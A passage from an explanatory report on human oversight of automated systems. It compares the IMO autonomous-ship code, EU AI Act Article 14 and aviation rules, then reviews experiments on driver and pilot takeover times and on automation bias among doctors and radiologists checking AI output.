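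Its firmest provision is that every ship should have a human master, who is responsible for its safe operation at all times, however much of the work is automated. The master may be ashore in a remote operations centre. Several masters may take turns during a voyage, but only one may be responsible at any moment. The full text, in IMO's *Report of the Maritime Safety Committee on Its 111th Session* (2026), does not limit a master to one ship. It allows one centre to operate several ships, but the national authority may have to review its approval if the centre assigns a second ship to operators approved for one.

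Under the IMO's code, the master should be on board whenever crew or other persons are. Read literally, this includes people an uncrewed ship has just rescued, even though its master may be hundreds of kilometres away. The chapter on rescue instead gives them a way to communicate with the centre ashore. The IMO will presumably have to reconcile the two provisions before the code becomes binding.

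The crew and remote operators who manage the ship should be able to understand the system's outputs, check its decisions where appropriate, and intervene. They should also have "ample time and sufficient information" to grasp the situation and assume control, though the code does not specify how much time is ample. It also expects them to be "always" able and prepared to take over from autonomous functions without risk to the task. No one can guarantee that a person will be ready to do so after watching an uneventful screen for three hours. The code recommends designing watch duties to keep people attentive, but leaves the method to the company.

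The degree of human control varies with the decision. An autonomous navigation system may draw up a voyage plan, but it should not use the plan until the master has checked and approved it (level 5 on the ten-level scale). The system can make collision-avoidance decisions itself. A summary accompanying the ship's safety certificate records how tasks are divided between people and machines, so a surveyor can compare the ship with what the authority approved. None of the car rules described above requires the division of tasks to be documented and certified in this way.

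### Transferring a ship between control centres

Suppose a centre in Norway hands a ship to a centre in Singapore halfway through a voyage. The new master should have enough time, resources and procedures to understand the situation, and should be fully familiar with the ship and the centre before assuming responsibility. Separate provisions cover the technical transfer:

- the two centres and the ship can exchange and synchronise all necessary information;
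- no two locations can exercise control at the same time;
- the ship is never without control during the transfer;
- both the centre and the ship clearly indicate where control lies.

The infusion pump's specification had to exclude the same errors. The transfer must also work while a centre is failing, which is harder because a failing centre may be unable to send the information the next master needs.

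People should be able to override the navigation system from any place where they can control navigation. The override should be simple, work immediately, and be independent of the navigation system. Independence matters here, as with the shared pressure sensor, because a fault in the navigation computer should not also disable the switch that turns it off.

If the ship leaves the conditions in which it can operate safely, it should enter a predefined "fallback state" and notify its crew and operators. Under the code, the designer chooses this state and may define several, since drifting could be safe in mid-ocean but disastrous near rocks. A lost connection can also trigger fallback. The master remains responsible for the ship during that time but may be unable to influence it, which breaks the rule that responsibility should not exceed ability. The IMO addresses this by having the company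 assess and test the fallback states before the voyage, while people can still change them.

Under one provision, ships should have measures to prevent machinery from starting autonomously or remotely while an authorised person is servicing it, and to ensure that it restarts safely afterwards. Such a provision would have helped the man who was under the forks in Washington State.

The ship should keep data for at least 30 days, detailed enough for investigators to reconstruct its operation, including automated decisions. For cars, the May proposal on the global technical regulation would record images from seven seconds before an event to seven seconds after it. If a crash came at the end of a ten-second handover, the images would miss the first three seconds. Other recorded data may show when the handover began, but not what the driver could have seen.

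### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act covers human oversight of "high-risk" systems, including AI safety components in the supply of water, gas and electricity, and AI in many medical devices. The Act leaves cars, aircraft and marine equipment largely to their own laws, so Article 14 does not apply to them directly.

Paragraph 1 requires providers (the companies that develop such systems or market them under their own name) to design the systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. Under paragraph 2, this oversight must aim to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including risks from reasonably foreseeable misuse. Paragraph 3 requires the oversight measures to suit the risk, the system's autonomy and its context. The provider may build the measures into the system, specify them for the user organisation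 to carry out, or both.

Paragraph 4 lists what the people assigned to oversight must be able to do, as far as is appropriate and proportionate:

- **(a)** understand the system's capacities and limits, and monitor it for anomalies;
- **(b)** stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking;
- **(c)** interpret the output correctly;
- **(d)** decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
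- **(e)** intervene, or interrupt the system with a stop button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state.

An inspector can test point (e) by pressing the button, if a safe halt exists. Stopping the drug would not be a safe halt for the infusion pump. Point (b) is much harder to inspect. A provider can put a warning about automation bias on the screen, but an inspector cannot directly observe whether the overseer is aware of the bias, and an overseer who is aware of it may still have it.

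Paragraph 5 is the most exact. When a system identifies a person remotely by biometric data, such as a face, the organisation using it may not act on the match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. The law allows exceptions in policing, migration, border control and asylum where this requirement would be disproportionate. It is easy to check that two people confirmed a match, but they may make the same mistake if they both trust the machine.

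Article 14 sets no time for intervening and no fallback if the overseer doesn't respond. The Act's separate robustness requirement mentions backup and fail-safe plans as possible measures. Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. This nearly matches authority with ability, but Article 26 does not mention workload, so a competent person may still have too much to oversee, such as forty screens at once.

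These duties were due to begin in August 2026. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since 27 July, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses that the Act lists, such as electricity supply, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Late standards were one reason for the delay. European committees are drafting EN 18229-3 to give providers more detailed requirements, but a draft gives no presumption of conformity with the Act. ISO/IEC 42105, the international guidance on human oversight, would also give none unless Europe adopted it as a harmonised standard.

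### Aircraft and industrial plants

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) grades AI by how much authority it leaves to the person. This requires a designer to state who may overrule whom, which a scale of automation alone does not. Under EASA's 2024 concept paper on machine learning, a pilot or controller keeps full authority when the AI gives information or advice, or carries out tasks under the person's direction. The person has partial authority when the AI decides and acts under supervision, and limited or no authority at the highest level. EASA's first formal proposal on trustworthy AI, published for comment in November 2025, covers AI that assists people or works in a team with them, but not AI at the highest level.

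In December 2025, the US cybersecurity agency CISA and partner agencies from several countries published non-binding guidance for industrial control systems, *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*. The agencies advise plant operators to keep people in the decision process, plan for the AI's failure, and watch for the loss of manual skills. They warn strongly against letting large language models make safety decisions in a plant, and hold that people remain responsible for functional safety. Their guidance is stricter than the technical report TR 5469, which would allow some AI inside a safety function.

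### A stopwatch or a judgement

An inspector can check the ten-second wait in Regulation 157 with a stopwatch, but a fixed wait doesn't suit every situation. Suppose tests showed that 95% of drivers take over safely within 6 seconds on an empty motorway but need 14 seconds at a lane closure in heavy traffic. A car that waits ten seconds would comply in both places, but at the lane closure it would stop waiting for many drivers who were about to respond. The ten-second figure would be almost useless for a ship, which at 15 knots moves 77 metres in that time, less than the length of most large cargo ships.

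"Ample time" suits the motorway, the lane closure and the ship because it means however much time each of them needs. But an inspector cannot apply it without knowing the 14-second figure. Someone must first run the experiment and decide that covering 95% of drivers is enough. Otherwise, the company's own opinion of what is ample will probably prevail.

Regulation 157 contains both kinds of clause, since it also requires the demand to leave sufficient time for a safe transition. This seems better than either clause alone. With a fixed number, a manufacturer can't argue that three seconds is plenty, and the general duty covers cases in which ten seconds is too short. Regulation 185 relies on the safety case, which could achieve the same result if assessors required manufacturers to state a time for each kind of situation and show the tests behind it. Under the IMO code, a company could similarly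 write into its operating documents that a relieving master gets 20 minutes, and surveyors could then watch a transfer to check whether that is enough.

The UN rules on driver assistance show one way to make clear which requirements a test can confirm. They use "shall" for what a system must always do, including in every relevant test; "shall aim to" for what it should generally achieve; and "shall be designed to" where an assessor has to examine the design instead.

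The texts also differ on the right to overrule the machine. On a ship, authorised people can take control immediately. Article 14 gives overseers the power to override in any particular situation. In automated cars, manufacturers may disable the manual controls during automated driving to prevent misuse, and the proposal on unavailable users would let the car refuse a request. These positions are compatible if the right to take control depends on a person's ability to do so. The ship's master has passed examinations, and the Act requires competent overseers, but nobody has checked whether a car's passenger is able to drive. A general clause that a human can always take over would be easy to test, but it would be dangerous in a car carrying a drunk passenger.

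| | UN Regulation 157 | UN texts of June 2026 | IMO code | AI Act, Article 14 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Legal status** | In force; binds countries that apply it | Global regulation: adopted, needs national law. Regulation 185: draft, objections until the end of January 2027 | In effect since July 2026, not mandatory | Law; duties apply from December 2027 or August 2028 |
| **Who must be able to take over** | Driver, belted in the seat | Fallback user, or nobody, depending on the system | Crew or remote operators, under one master | People whom the user organisation assigns |
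| **Time to take over** | At least 10 seconds before the car starts to stop, except after a severe failure; also "sufficient time" | Depends on the situation | "Ample time" | None stated |
| **Information** | Transition demand that grows stronger within 4 seconds | Checks of readiness; proposals would add detailed warnings | Enough to understand the situation; alerts; place of control | Capacities, limits and output that people can interpret |
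| **If nobody responds** | Car slows to a stop in its lane | Mitigated risk condition | Predefined fallback state if the ship leaves its safe operating conditions | Nothing specified |
| **Who is responsible** | Driver for taking over on request; manufacturer for the system's design | Manufacturer for the safety case; fallback user, if any, for taking over | The master, at all times | Provider for design; user organisation for assigning competent people |

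## Experiments on taking over from a machine

Whether ten seconds is enough for a driver, or 20 minutes for a ship's master, depends on how fast people can take control of something they have not been watching. Researchers have studied this mostly with drivers in simulators, and more recently with airline pilots.

### How a takeover study works

In a typical study, a volunteer does something unrelated to driving, such as reading or a task on a tablet, while sitting in a simulated car that drives itself. This secondary task keeps the driver's attention off the road until, at a moment the researchers have chosen, the car gives a warning, usually a sound and a symbol on the dashboard. Cameras and sensors record when the driver looks up, touches the wheel, and brakes or steers. In test-track studies the car is real, so the researchers must stage a hazard that a volunteer can hit without injury.

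"Takeover time" usually means the time from the warning to the driver's first deliberate action. Drivers also nudge the controls by accident, so many researchers count only a steering movement of more than 2 degrees or a brake pedal pressed more than 10% of the way. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2025), a review of 100 articles, notes that other researchers measure only until the driver is physically ready. Getting ready is partly a reflex and takes about as long in an easy situation as in a hard one, but deciding what to do takes longer in a hard one, so the two definitions can give quite different results.

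A driver can respond quickly without having the car under control. A driver who stamps on the brake after two seconds has a short takeover time, but the car may still be sliding two seconds later. Researchers therefore measure the quality of a takeover separately from takeover time, for example by how sharply the car brakes or swerves and whether the driver checks the mirrors.

### Five seconds or seven

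Many later studies build on an experiment in a BMW simulator by Gold, Damböck and colleagues (2013), in *"Take over!" How long does it take to get the driver back into the loop?*. The car drove itself along a three-lane motorway at 120 km/h while 32 BMW employees did a visual task on a screen. The researchers told them that the system was flawless and would alert them if they had to take over. After about 14 minutes, the vehicle ahead swerved away and revealed a crash in their lane. Half the drivers got a warning five seconds before impact, and the rest got one seven seconds before. Another group drove the same road by hand, with no screen task and no warning.

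The analysis covers 28 of the automated drivers and 13 of the manual ones.

| | First deliberate action | Time left before impact | Average acceleration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated, 5 s warning | 2.1 s | 2.9 s | 6.8 m/s² |
| Automated, 7 s warning | 2.9 s | 4.1 s | 5.7 m/s² |
| By hand, 5 s to impact | 1.2 s | 3.8 s | 2.9 m/s² |

Drivers who got two extra seconds spent about 0.8 of them before acting and kept 1.2 for the manoeuvre. They braked less and steered around the crash more often. When they acted, these automated drivers had slightly more time left than people who were driving by hand and had five seconds, yet they braked or swerved about twice as hard. Lack of time was only part of the problem, because the automated drivers also had to find out what the traffic around them was doing, which the manual drivers already knew. Only a minority of the automated drivers looked over their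 shoulder before changing lanes, and Gold and colleagues note that a car in the blind spot could have caused a collision in either group.

The groups were small (only five people drove by hand with five seconds to impact), so the exact ratios deserve little weight.

### Drivers who are in no hurry

Most early experiments tested takeovers in emergencies. Eriksson and Stanton (2017), in *Take-over time in highly automated vehicles*, studied routine ones, such as when the car is leaving the motorway. Their 26 drivers either monitored the system or read a newspaper until it prompted them to take over. They took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds, according to *takeover time in driverless cars crucial to safety*, an article in the engineering magazine Eureka. Those reading a newspaper took longer, and their times varied more.

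The driver who took the longest, 25.7 seconds, may not have needed that long, since a driver who knows there is no danger may finish reading a paragraph before taking over. This offers designers only limited reassurance, because a driver who misjudges the urgency of a real request can respond just as late as one who is unable to respond sooner.

*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 studies with 4,556 participants. The studies reported 520 average takeover times, ranging from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, with a mean of 2.72 seconds. The paper also compared pairs of conditions within the same study, which gives a better idea of cause and effect.

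| Change in conditions | Effect on average takeover time |
|---|---|
| Longer time available | +1.35 s |
| Holding a phone or tablet | +1.33 s |
| Eyes closed beforehand* | +1.19 s |
| Other traffic nearby* | +0.49 s |
| Second takeover instead of first | −1.00 s |
| Warning by sound instead of by sight alone* | −1.41 s |

*Five or fewer studies.

Age had no consistent effect. The top row matters most for anyone writing a rule, because it means that people take longer to take over when they have more time. A takeover time measured with a seven-second warning depends partly on the length of the warning, so a committee can't treat it as the time people need.

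Only five of the 129 studies used a real car. The newer review by Liang and colleagues adds data on 1,143 takeovers from four manufacturers, which Francesca Favarò and two co-authors published in 2019. The reviewers calculated an average takeover time of 1.14 seconds, less than half the average in the meta-analysis. It would be rash to shorten warnings on that basis, because people testing a manufacturer's prototype are probably watching for trouble, whereas the owner of a finished car may be watching a film. But the comparison does show that results from a simulator may not hold on the road.

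The review also weakens the case for any single warning time. Across 11 studies that tested fixed times, recommendations ranged from 5 to 15 seconds. One team found 7 seconds suitable between 100 and 130 km/h but too long at 80 km/h. Another reported that older people preferred 45 seconds of warning over 15. Researchers disagree partly because some want the safest takeover, some the most comfortable, and some an efficient one.

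### Why an average cannot set a limit

Takeover times cannot be negative, but a few people take very long to respond, so the distribution has a long tail on the slow side. A log-normal curve, in which the logarithms of the times follow a bell shape, often describes such data reasonably well. Its two parameters are the median and a measure of spread called sigma (σ).

Take an illustrative median of 3 seconds and a σ of 0.6. The share of people slower than 10 seconds is

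1 − Φ(ln(10/3) ÷ 0.6) = 1 − Φ(2.01) ≈ 2.2%,

where Φ is the proportion of a standard bell curve that lies below a given value. In a million takeover requests, about 22,000 would go unanswered for more than ten seconds, although the average response takes only 3.6 seconds. To cover 99% of people the car would have to wait 12.1 seconds, and to cover 99.9% it would have to wait 19.2.

The result depends heavily on σ. Zhang and colleagues found that the mean was typically 1.123 times the median in studies that reported both. For a log-normal distribution, that ratio implies a σ of about 0.48. σ is probably higher for the general public than for a group of volunteers who all face the same hazard, but the ratio isn't enough to determine the right value.

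| σ | Average | Slower than 10 s | In a million requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.48 | 3.4 s | 0.6% | about 6,000 |
| 0.6 | 3.6 s | 2.2% | about 22,000 |
| 0.7 | 3.8 s | 4.3% | about 43,000 |

From the top row to the bottom, the average rises by less than half a second, but the number of late responses rises sevenfold. Two experiments with nearly the same average could therefore imply very different limits.

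Small samples make this worse. If 2.2% of people take longer than ten seconds, an experiment with 20 participants has a 64% chance of including none of them. Many of the studies in the meta-analysis were about that size. Because the meta-analysis uses averages, its spread shows differences between groups, not between drivers. Martens and Zhang, who both worked on the meta-analysis, warned in *Transition from automated to manual driving* (2020) that individual times could have been much longer, and that collisions are outliers in the distribution. In *'Takeover time' in driverless cars crucial to safety* (2017), the University of Southampton likewise urged designers to work from the range Eriksson and Stanton had found.

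A late response does not necessarily cause a crash, but about 22,000 times in a million, the car's fallback has to work.

### Looking straight at the obstacle

All this assumes that a driver who is looking at the road and holding the wheel will respond. In *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (2018), Victor, Tivesten and colleagues, a Volvo team, tested that assumption in three test-track experiments with 106 drivers, who had to supervise highly reliable automation. After 30 minutes, the vehicle in front moved out of the lane and revealed either a stationary car or a garbage bag.

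Reminders to supervise kept drivers' eyes on the road and hands on the wheel. Drivers also received explicit instructions about the system's limits and their own duties. Even so, 21 of 76 drivers (28%) crashed while looking at the object. With a sample of that size, the true proportion could plausibly be between 19% and 39%.

These drivers had the authority to brake and, as far as anyone could observe, the ability, but they did not understand that they needed to act. They seem to have expected the car to deal with the obstacle, so they did not respond to it, and the car did not either.

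The finding is a problem for rules that judge readiness by gaze, because a camera check of whether these drivers were looking at the relevant part of the road would have passed them. It is also a problem for car makers, because a 72% rate of avoiding a hazard is well below the 90% they need before they may class a fault as "normally controllable". The hazard here was a limit of the system and not a fault, so the class doesn't strictly apply, but the drivers' difficulty would be the same.

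### One pilot flying, one asleep

Aircraft makers would like one pilot to fly the cruise alone while the other sleeps, so that long flights need fewer pilots. EASA, the EU's aviation safety agency, commissioned the Dutch and German aerospace centres, NLR and DLR, to examine whether this could be as safe as having two pilots at the controls.

One trial in *Nominal and Failure Condition Simulator Studies* (Rutten, Niedermeier and Buch, 2025) put nine crews through two flights in an Airbus A350 simulator. The captain left the cockpit and the co-pilot flew alone. On one flight, a passenger became seriously ill while bad weather closed Lisbon, the most likely place to land. On the other, two hydraulic systems failed over the North Atlantic. The co-pilot could call the captain back, but the captain was not to act or take part in decisions until 15 minutes after the call. The delay was meant to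 allow for sleep inertia, the grogginess and poor thinking that follow waking.

The rule often failed in an emergency. On the flight with the sick passenger, five of the nine captains became active too early. In 8 of the 18 runs the co-pilot began a diversion without waiting for the captain, and in four of those the crew later changed the airport. One co-pilot had picked Lisbon without noticing that it had closed. Another co-pilot did wait for the captain after the double failure and kept flying towards Iceland, although the aircraft's warning was to land as soon as possible and the airports in Britain were getting further away.

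Under this procedure, the captain is responsible for the flight but is not allowed to decide anything. The co-pilot can decide but regards the diversion as the captain's decision. Several pilots understandably found the fixed wait artificial.

The returning captains rated their own awareness of the situation higher than the co-pilots did. On the flight with the hydraulic failures, the median scores were 46.9 and 32.8. This sounds reassuring until one looks at how the researchers calculated the score:

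awareness = understanding − (demands of the situation − attention available).

A captain who has to sit and watch faces few demands, and so can score higher than a busy co-pilot without knowing more.

None of the captains in this trial had slept. They waited in a briefing room or at a coffee bar, knowing that someone would soon fetch them. Rutten, Fischer and colleagues (2025), in *Ancillary Report on Task 4 "Duration of sleep inertia" and Task 6*, therefore let pilots sleep in an A320 simulator and measured their sleep with electrodes on their faces. The crews arrived at three in the morning. For three crews, an airport closure ended the rest period after 67 minutes, and an engine caught fire three minutes later. The other two crews rested for the full two and a half hours and met the same fire about 40 minutes later.

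Crews whose pilot had just woken completed the emergency actions as fast as the other crews. But one of the three woken pilots did not consider himself fit to act, and his colleague had to do everything alone. With only three woken pilots, this result is compatible with a true rate anywhere from 1% to 91%. The researchers had planned to test ten crews, each in both conditions, but could not recruit enough pilots.

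The project's overall conclusion, in Rutten, Zon and Roelen (2025), in *Final report on risk assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs*, is that equivalent safety "can currently not be demonstrated". It is the researchers' view and does not bind EASA. They give several reasons:

- **Sleep inertia** can last up to 35 minutes. After a sudden loss of cabin pressure at 35,000 feet, a person stays usefully conscious for 15 to 30 seconds, and the sleeping pilot would have to wake, understand and put on a mask in that time.
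- **A pilot who collapses** needs someone to notice. In an older simulation, colleagues spotted subtle incapacitation after 90 seconds on average, and no single instrument yet detects every form of it.
- **Cross-checking** disappears. A lone pilot can check their own work, but is likely to miss the mistake that led to it.
- **Toilet breaks** come a little more than two hours apart on average for healthy pilots, and the tested rest period was two and a half.

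IFALPA, the international federation of pilots' associations, has cited the researchers' conclusion in a paper to the UN's aviation agency and doubts that anyone could ever manage the new risks adequately. Its members' jobs are at stake, though that doesn't make it wrong. The researchers' finding is narrower. They could not assess the systems meant to replace the second pilot because the manufacturers had not given them details. The burden of proof lies with the manufacturers, and they have not met it. EASA had already postponed its decision from 2027 to 2030, as *EASA Delays Reduced-Crew Operations Decision to 2030* (Goytia, 2025) reported in January 2025.

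### Remote operators

A remote operator who takes over a car or ship is in some ways worse off than the returning captain. The captain knew the aircraft, had flown the first part of the route and had discussed alternative airports before leaving, whereas an operator in a control centre may be dealing with the vehicle for the first time. But the operator is awake, and doesn't have to act immediately if a car has already stopped somewhere safe.

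The Lisbon closure could be a model for testing remote operators. The researchers told the co-pilot about the closure while the captain was away, so the crew could use the news properly only if the co-pilot passed it on. In such a trial, something important could happen before the call, such as a sensor fault that has since cleared, and the researchers would check whether the operator learned of it before giving a command. Measuring only the time to the first command would reward operators who didn't ask what had happened earlier.

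A trial with one vehicle per operator would also miss the delays that occur when vehicles have to wait for help. Suppose one person supports 20 cars, each of which calls for help at random about once in ten hours, and each call takes five minutes. The operator would have only two calls and ten minutes of work an hour, but about one call in six would arrive while they were busy with another car. If a network failure or a flooded road makes several cars call together, the average workload is no use for estimating the wait. Calls from ships would be rarer, but each would take much longer.

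### What volunteers cannot show

Volunteers in an experiment face an emergency within the hour, whereas a real one may come once in years of use. Zhang and colleagues found that people are about a second faster on their second takeover, and about half a second faster when they can anticipate the request. Experiments that repeat the request, or whose participants guess the purpose, will therefore make drivers look quicker than they would be in a real emergency.

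Habit is even harder to reproduce in an experiment. The Volvo drivers had 30 minutes to get used to the car, and 28% of them crashed. After six months without an incident, people may trust the car more, or they may have learned its weak points. A half-hour session cannot show which. The test operator in the fatal Uber crash in Tempe, Arizona, had been doing the job for far longer than any volunteer.

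Few experiments last long enough to tire the participants, but the A320 study did. Four of its five crews reported high fatigue while one pilot was flying alone, and several pilots thought they had briefly nodded off. The meta-analysis left drowsiness out of its list of factors because so few papers recorded it.

People who know they are in a test may try harder than usual, but they may also take risks because a simulated crash doesn't hurt, so the results could be biased either way. The participants also aren't typical. The drivers who used automation in Gold's study worked for a car maker and were 28 years old on average, and all 18 pilots in the A350 trial were men. These problems probably make laboratory results too favourable, at least for people who have stopped paying attention.

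### Longer warnings, or no reliance on the driver

Researchers draw opposite lessons from this evidence. Liang and colleagues want better warnings, and propose that the car estimate how long the driver will need to take over in the current situation. It would then add a "takeover buffer", the time left once the driver has control. The estimate might use how distracted the driver is and how often they have taken over before. The buffer should be small, because a driver who sees no reason for a request may treat it as a false alarm. The team presents the relationship between warning time and performance as a hypothesis that still needs testing.

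Victor and colleagues think automation should either not rely on the driver at all or make it unmistakable that the driver is in charge and the car is only assisting. That would rule out the arrangement in Regulation 157, where drivers may look away but must take back control when asked. The researchers' experiment did not test that arrangement, since its drivers were supposed to supervise throughout, but it gives a reason to distrust any readiness check that relies on drivers' eyes and hands. *Why it's hard for humans to have the final say over AI*, a Financial Times column in The Straits Times, takes the Volvo result further and argues that an illusion of human control can be more dangerous than a clear absence of control.

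A car can easily give a long warning before the end of a motorway, but not before an unexpected obstacle. To give 99.9% of the drivers in the example above enough time to take over, it would have to warn them 19.2 seconds ahead. At 130 km/h, it would need to recognise the problem almost 700 metres away. Monitoring the driver's readiness does not help the car detect problems from further away, so it needs a fallback for surprises that works without the driver.

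But a fallback only helps when drivers do not respond. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the car's emergency stop ends badly once in 1,000 times. Of a million requests, 22,000 go unanswered for ten seconds, and about 22 of those end badly. A 15-second warning would cut that to about four, and a stop that ended badly a tenth as often would cut it to about two. Suppose also that 1% of the drivers who respond in time then steer or brake wrongly. The fallback would not start in any of those nearly 9,800 cases, because the car would register the handover as successful.

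The evidence gives more reason to worry about drivers who respond quickly but carelessly than about those who respond slowly. Gold's drivers reacted in two or three seconds and changed lanes without checking their blind spot. A longer warning would help some of them. It would also help if the car kept monitoring the road after the driver took the wheel and could still brake for an obstacle. The proposals for a gradual handover in the UN rules would allow this.

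## Experiments on people checking machine decisions

A radiologist who reads mammograms (X-ray images of the breast) rarely has to act within seconds. If a program has already marked the image, she has to judge whether the program is right. Many safety cases rely on a person to make this kind of check. The main threat to it is automation bias, which overseers should stay aware of under Article 14 of the EU AI Act. Experiments can measure how many mistakes people miss because of this bias.

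### Better than people alone, worse than the better of the two

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured how well people alone, an AI system alone, and the two together did a task. Across 370 comparisons, people with AI scored on average 0.64 standard deviations higher than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations lower than either people alone or AI alone, whichever did better.

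When people had to choose between fixed options, as in most safety checks, human and machine together did 0.27 worse than the better of the two alone. When people had to create something, such as a text or an image, the combination did 0.19 better, but with only 34 comparisons that gain could be due to chance.

It also mattered who was better at the task to begin with. Two tasks from one set of experiments, with an AI that was right 73% of the time in both, show the pattern:

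| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Classifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task can also judge when to trust the machine. People who can barely tell a fake review from a real one have little basis for overruling the machine.

Those experiments mostly used older kinds of AI. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis for generative AI, with 1,955 comparisons from 420 papers. People with AI scored 0.53 higher than people alone and 0.35 lower than the better of people alone and AI alone. The second figure is less certain because only 171 comparisons included a test of the AI on its own. AI agents also did nearly all the searching and data extraction, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage.

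In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) gave some doctors access to GPT-4 and others only conventional resources. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, reports that the doctors with GPT-4 scored 76%, the others 74%, and GPT-4 alone 92%. The difference between the two groups of doctors could easily be chance.

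An organisation that only compares its staff's results with and without AI will therefore usually find an improvement, and may credit the human check with a benefit that came from the machine. However, these averages count every mistake equally, so they don't prove that the check is useless. A reviewer who introduces errors in several trivial cases but prevents one death may be well worth having.

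### What happens when the automation fails

Older research compared different amounts of automation. A 2014 meta-analysis of 18 studies by Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, which they describe in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* (2020), found that people performed better and had a lighter workload when the machine did more, as long as it worked. When it failed, people who had relied on more automation performed worse and knew less about what was going on. The researchers call this the lumberjack effect, because taller trees fall harder. The harm was most likely when the machine moved from analysing information to choosing the action.

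*The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (Jamieson and Skraaning, 2020) found no such trade-off among licensed crews in a full nuclear control room simulator. With more automation, the crews were more aware of the situation and handled failures no worse.

Wickens and colleagues replied that the automation in that experiment had never failed. It guided the crews through procedures, and the fault was a broken valve in the plant. They also objected that each condition had only eight crews, and that the awareness test measured whether operators knew which readings were important, not what the readings were. The objection about the valve seems decisive, because a working assistant should help a crew deal with a broken valve. But the 18 earlier studies included hardly any professionals in realistic settings, and Wickens and colleagues accept that the question remains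 open for such cases.

A newer experiment did make the automation fail. Griffiths, Bowden and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation*, had 204 students do a simulated air traffic control task. For half the students, the computer highlighted aircraft at the same height on converging paths and left the students to decide whether the aircraft would come too close (a conflict). For the other half, the computer moved one of the aircraft itself. Both versions missed the same 6 of 30 conflicts. The students whose computer normally acted for them took longer to deal with the conflicts it missed. In both groups, students resolved fewer of the missed conflicts when their workload or fatigue was higher than usual.

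The students had little experience, and their automation failed one time in five, far more often than anyone would accept in a real control centre. Generative AI is different again because untrained members of the public use it for almost any task. Pak, Rovira and McLaughlin (2026), in *GenAI as complete cognitive automation for untrained users at population scale*, point out that researchers have established the lumberjack effect only in trained operators doing limited tasks, and nobody yet knows whether it is weaker or stronger in everyone else.

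### Why a human check adds less than it seems

Imagine a machine that makes a mistake in 1 case in 100, and a reviewer who checks every case. In tests on ordinary cases the reviewer misses 1 mistake in 10. If she is just as good at catching the machine's mistakes, the share of cases that end up wrong is

0.01 × 0.1 = 0.001, or 1 in 1,000.

But the machine's mistakes may look right. If she misses 6 in 10 of them, the share is

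0.01 × 0.6 = 0.006, or 6 in 1,000.

The check then removes 40% of the mistakes instead of 90%, although neither the machine nor the reviewer has become worse at the task when working alone. The shared pressure sensor weakened the chemical plant's safeguards in the same way, by making them fail together.

One cause is that some cases are hard for both people and machines. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* reports how a program scored the earlier mammograms of women who turned out to have breast cancer. The program gave its highest score to 93.5% of the cancers that radiologists had found at screening, but to only 44.5% of "interval" cancers, which come to light between screening rounds. Some interval cancers are too small to see at screening, but the program would still give radiologists the least help with the cancers they have the most trouble finding.

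The other cause is that the output changes the reviewer's judgement. Sánchez describes an experiment in which radiologists rated mammograms after seeing a rating that supposedly came from an AI. The least experienced readers were correct 79.7% of the time when that rating was right and 19.8% when it was wrong, compared with 82.3% and 45.5% for the most experienced. In the example above, the least experienced readers would let through about 8 mistakes per 1,000 cases, and the most experienced about 5.5. This was a simulated reading session, and clinicians in other settings have done better. *Black Box Warning*, a paper on language models in infectious disease medicine, cites a study in which clinicians accepted a computer's wrong diagnosis of an irregular heartbeat in about a quarter of cases, which would let through about 2.5 mistakes per 1,000.

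A reviewer can also overrule the machine when it is right. If the machine errs with probability m, and the reviewer corrects a share c of its mistakes but spoils a share s of its correct outputs, the check reduces mistakes only if

m × c > (1 − m) × s.

With m at 1 in 100 and c at 40%, the reviewer must spoil fewer than about 1 correct output in 250. This gets harder as the machine improves, because there are fewer mistakes to correct and more correct outputs to spoil. The people checking hotel reviews spoiled more outputs than they corrected, so adding them lowered the AI's score from 73% to 69%.

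### Doctors with faulty advice

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a trial in Pakistan in the summer of 2025 that tested whether training protects doctors from a language model's mistakes. All 44 doctors had completed a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate AI output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations. About 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. For half the doctors, the researchers had deliberately put errors in the recommendations for three cases.

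Doctors given error-free advice scored 84.9% on diagnostic reasoning, and those given faulty advice scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The faulty advice contained errors in only half the cases, so if both groups did equally well on the rest, the loss in the cases with errors may have been about twice as large, or 28 points.

The trial had no group without AI, so it can't show whether faulty advice is worse than none. Another experiment, with 223 healthcare professionals, suggests that it is. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, an article on medical education, reports that wrong recommendations made them less accurate than they were without AI.

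### AI in breast screening

The best clinical evidence in favour of combining people and AI comes from MASAI, a Swedish trial that randomly assigned 105,934 women to two ways of reading mammograms. In the standard group, two radiologists read every examination. In the other group, an AI program scored each examination from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. The program also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists.

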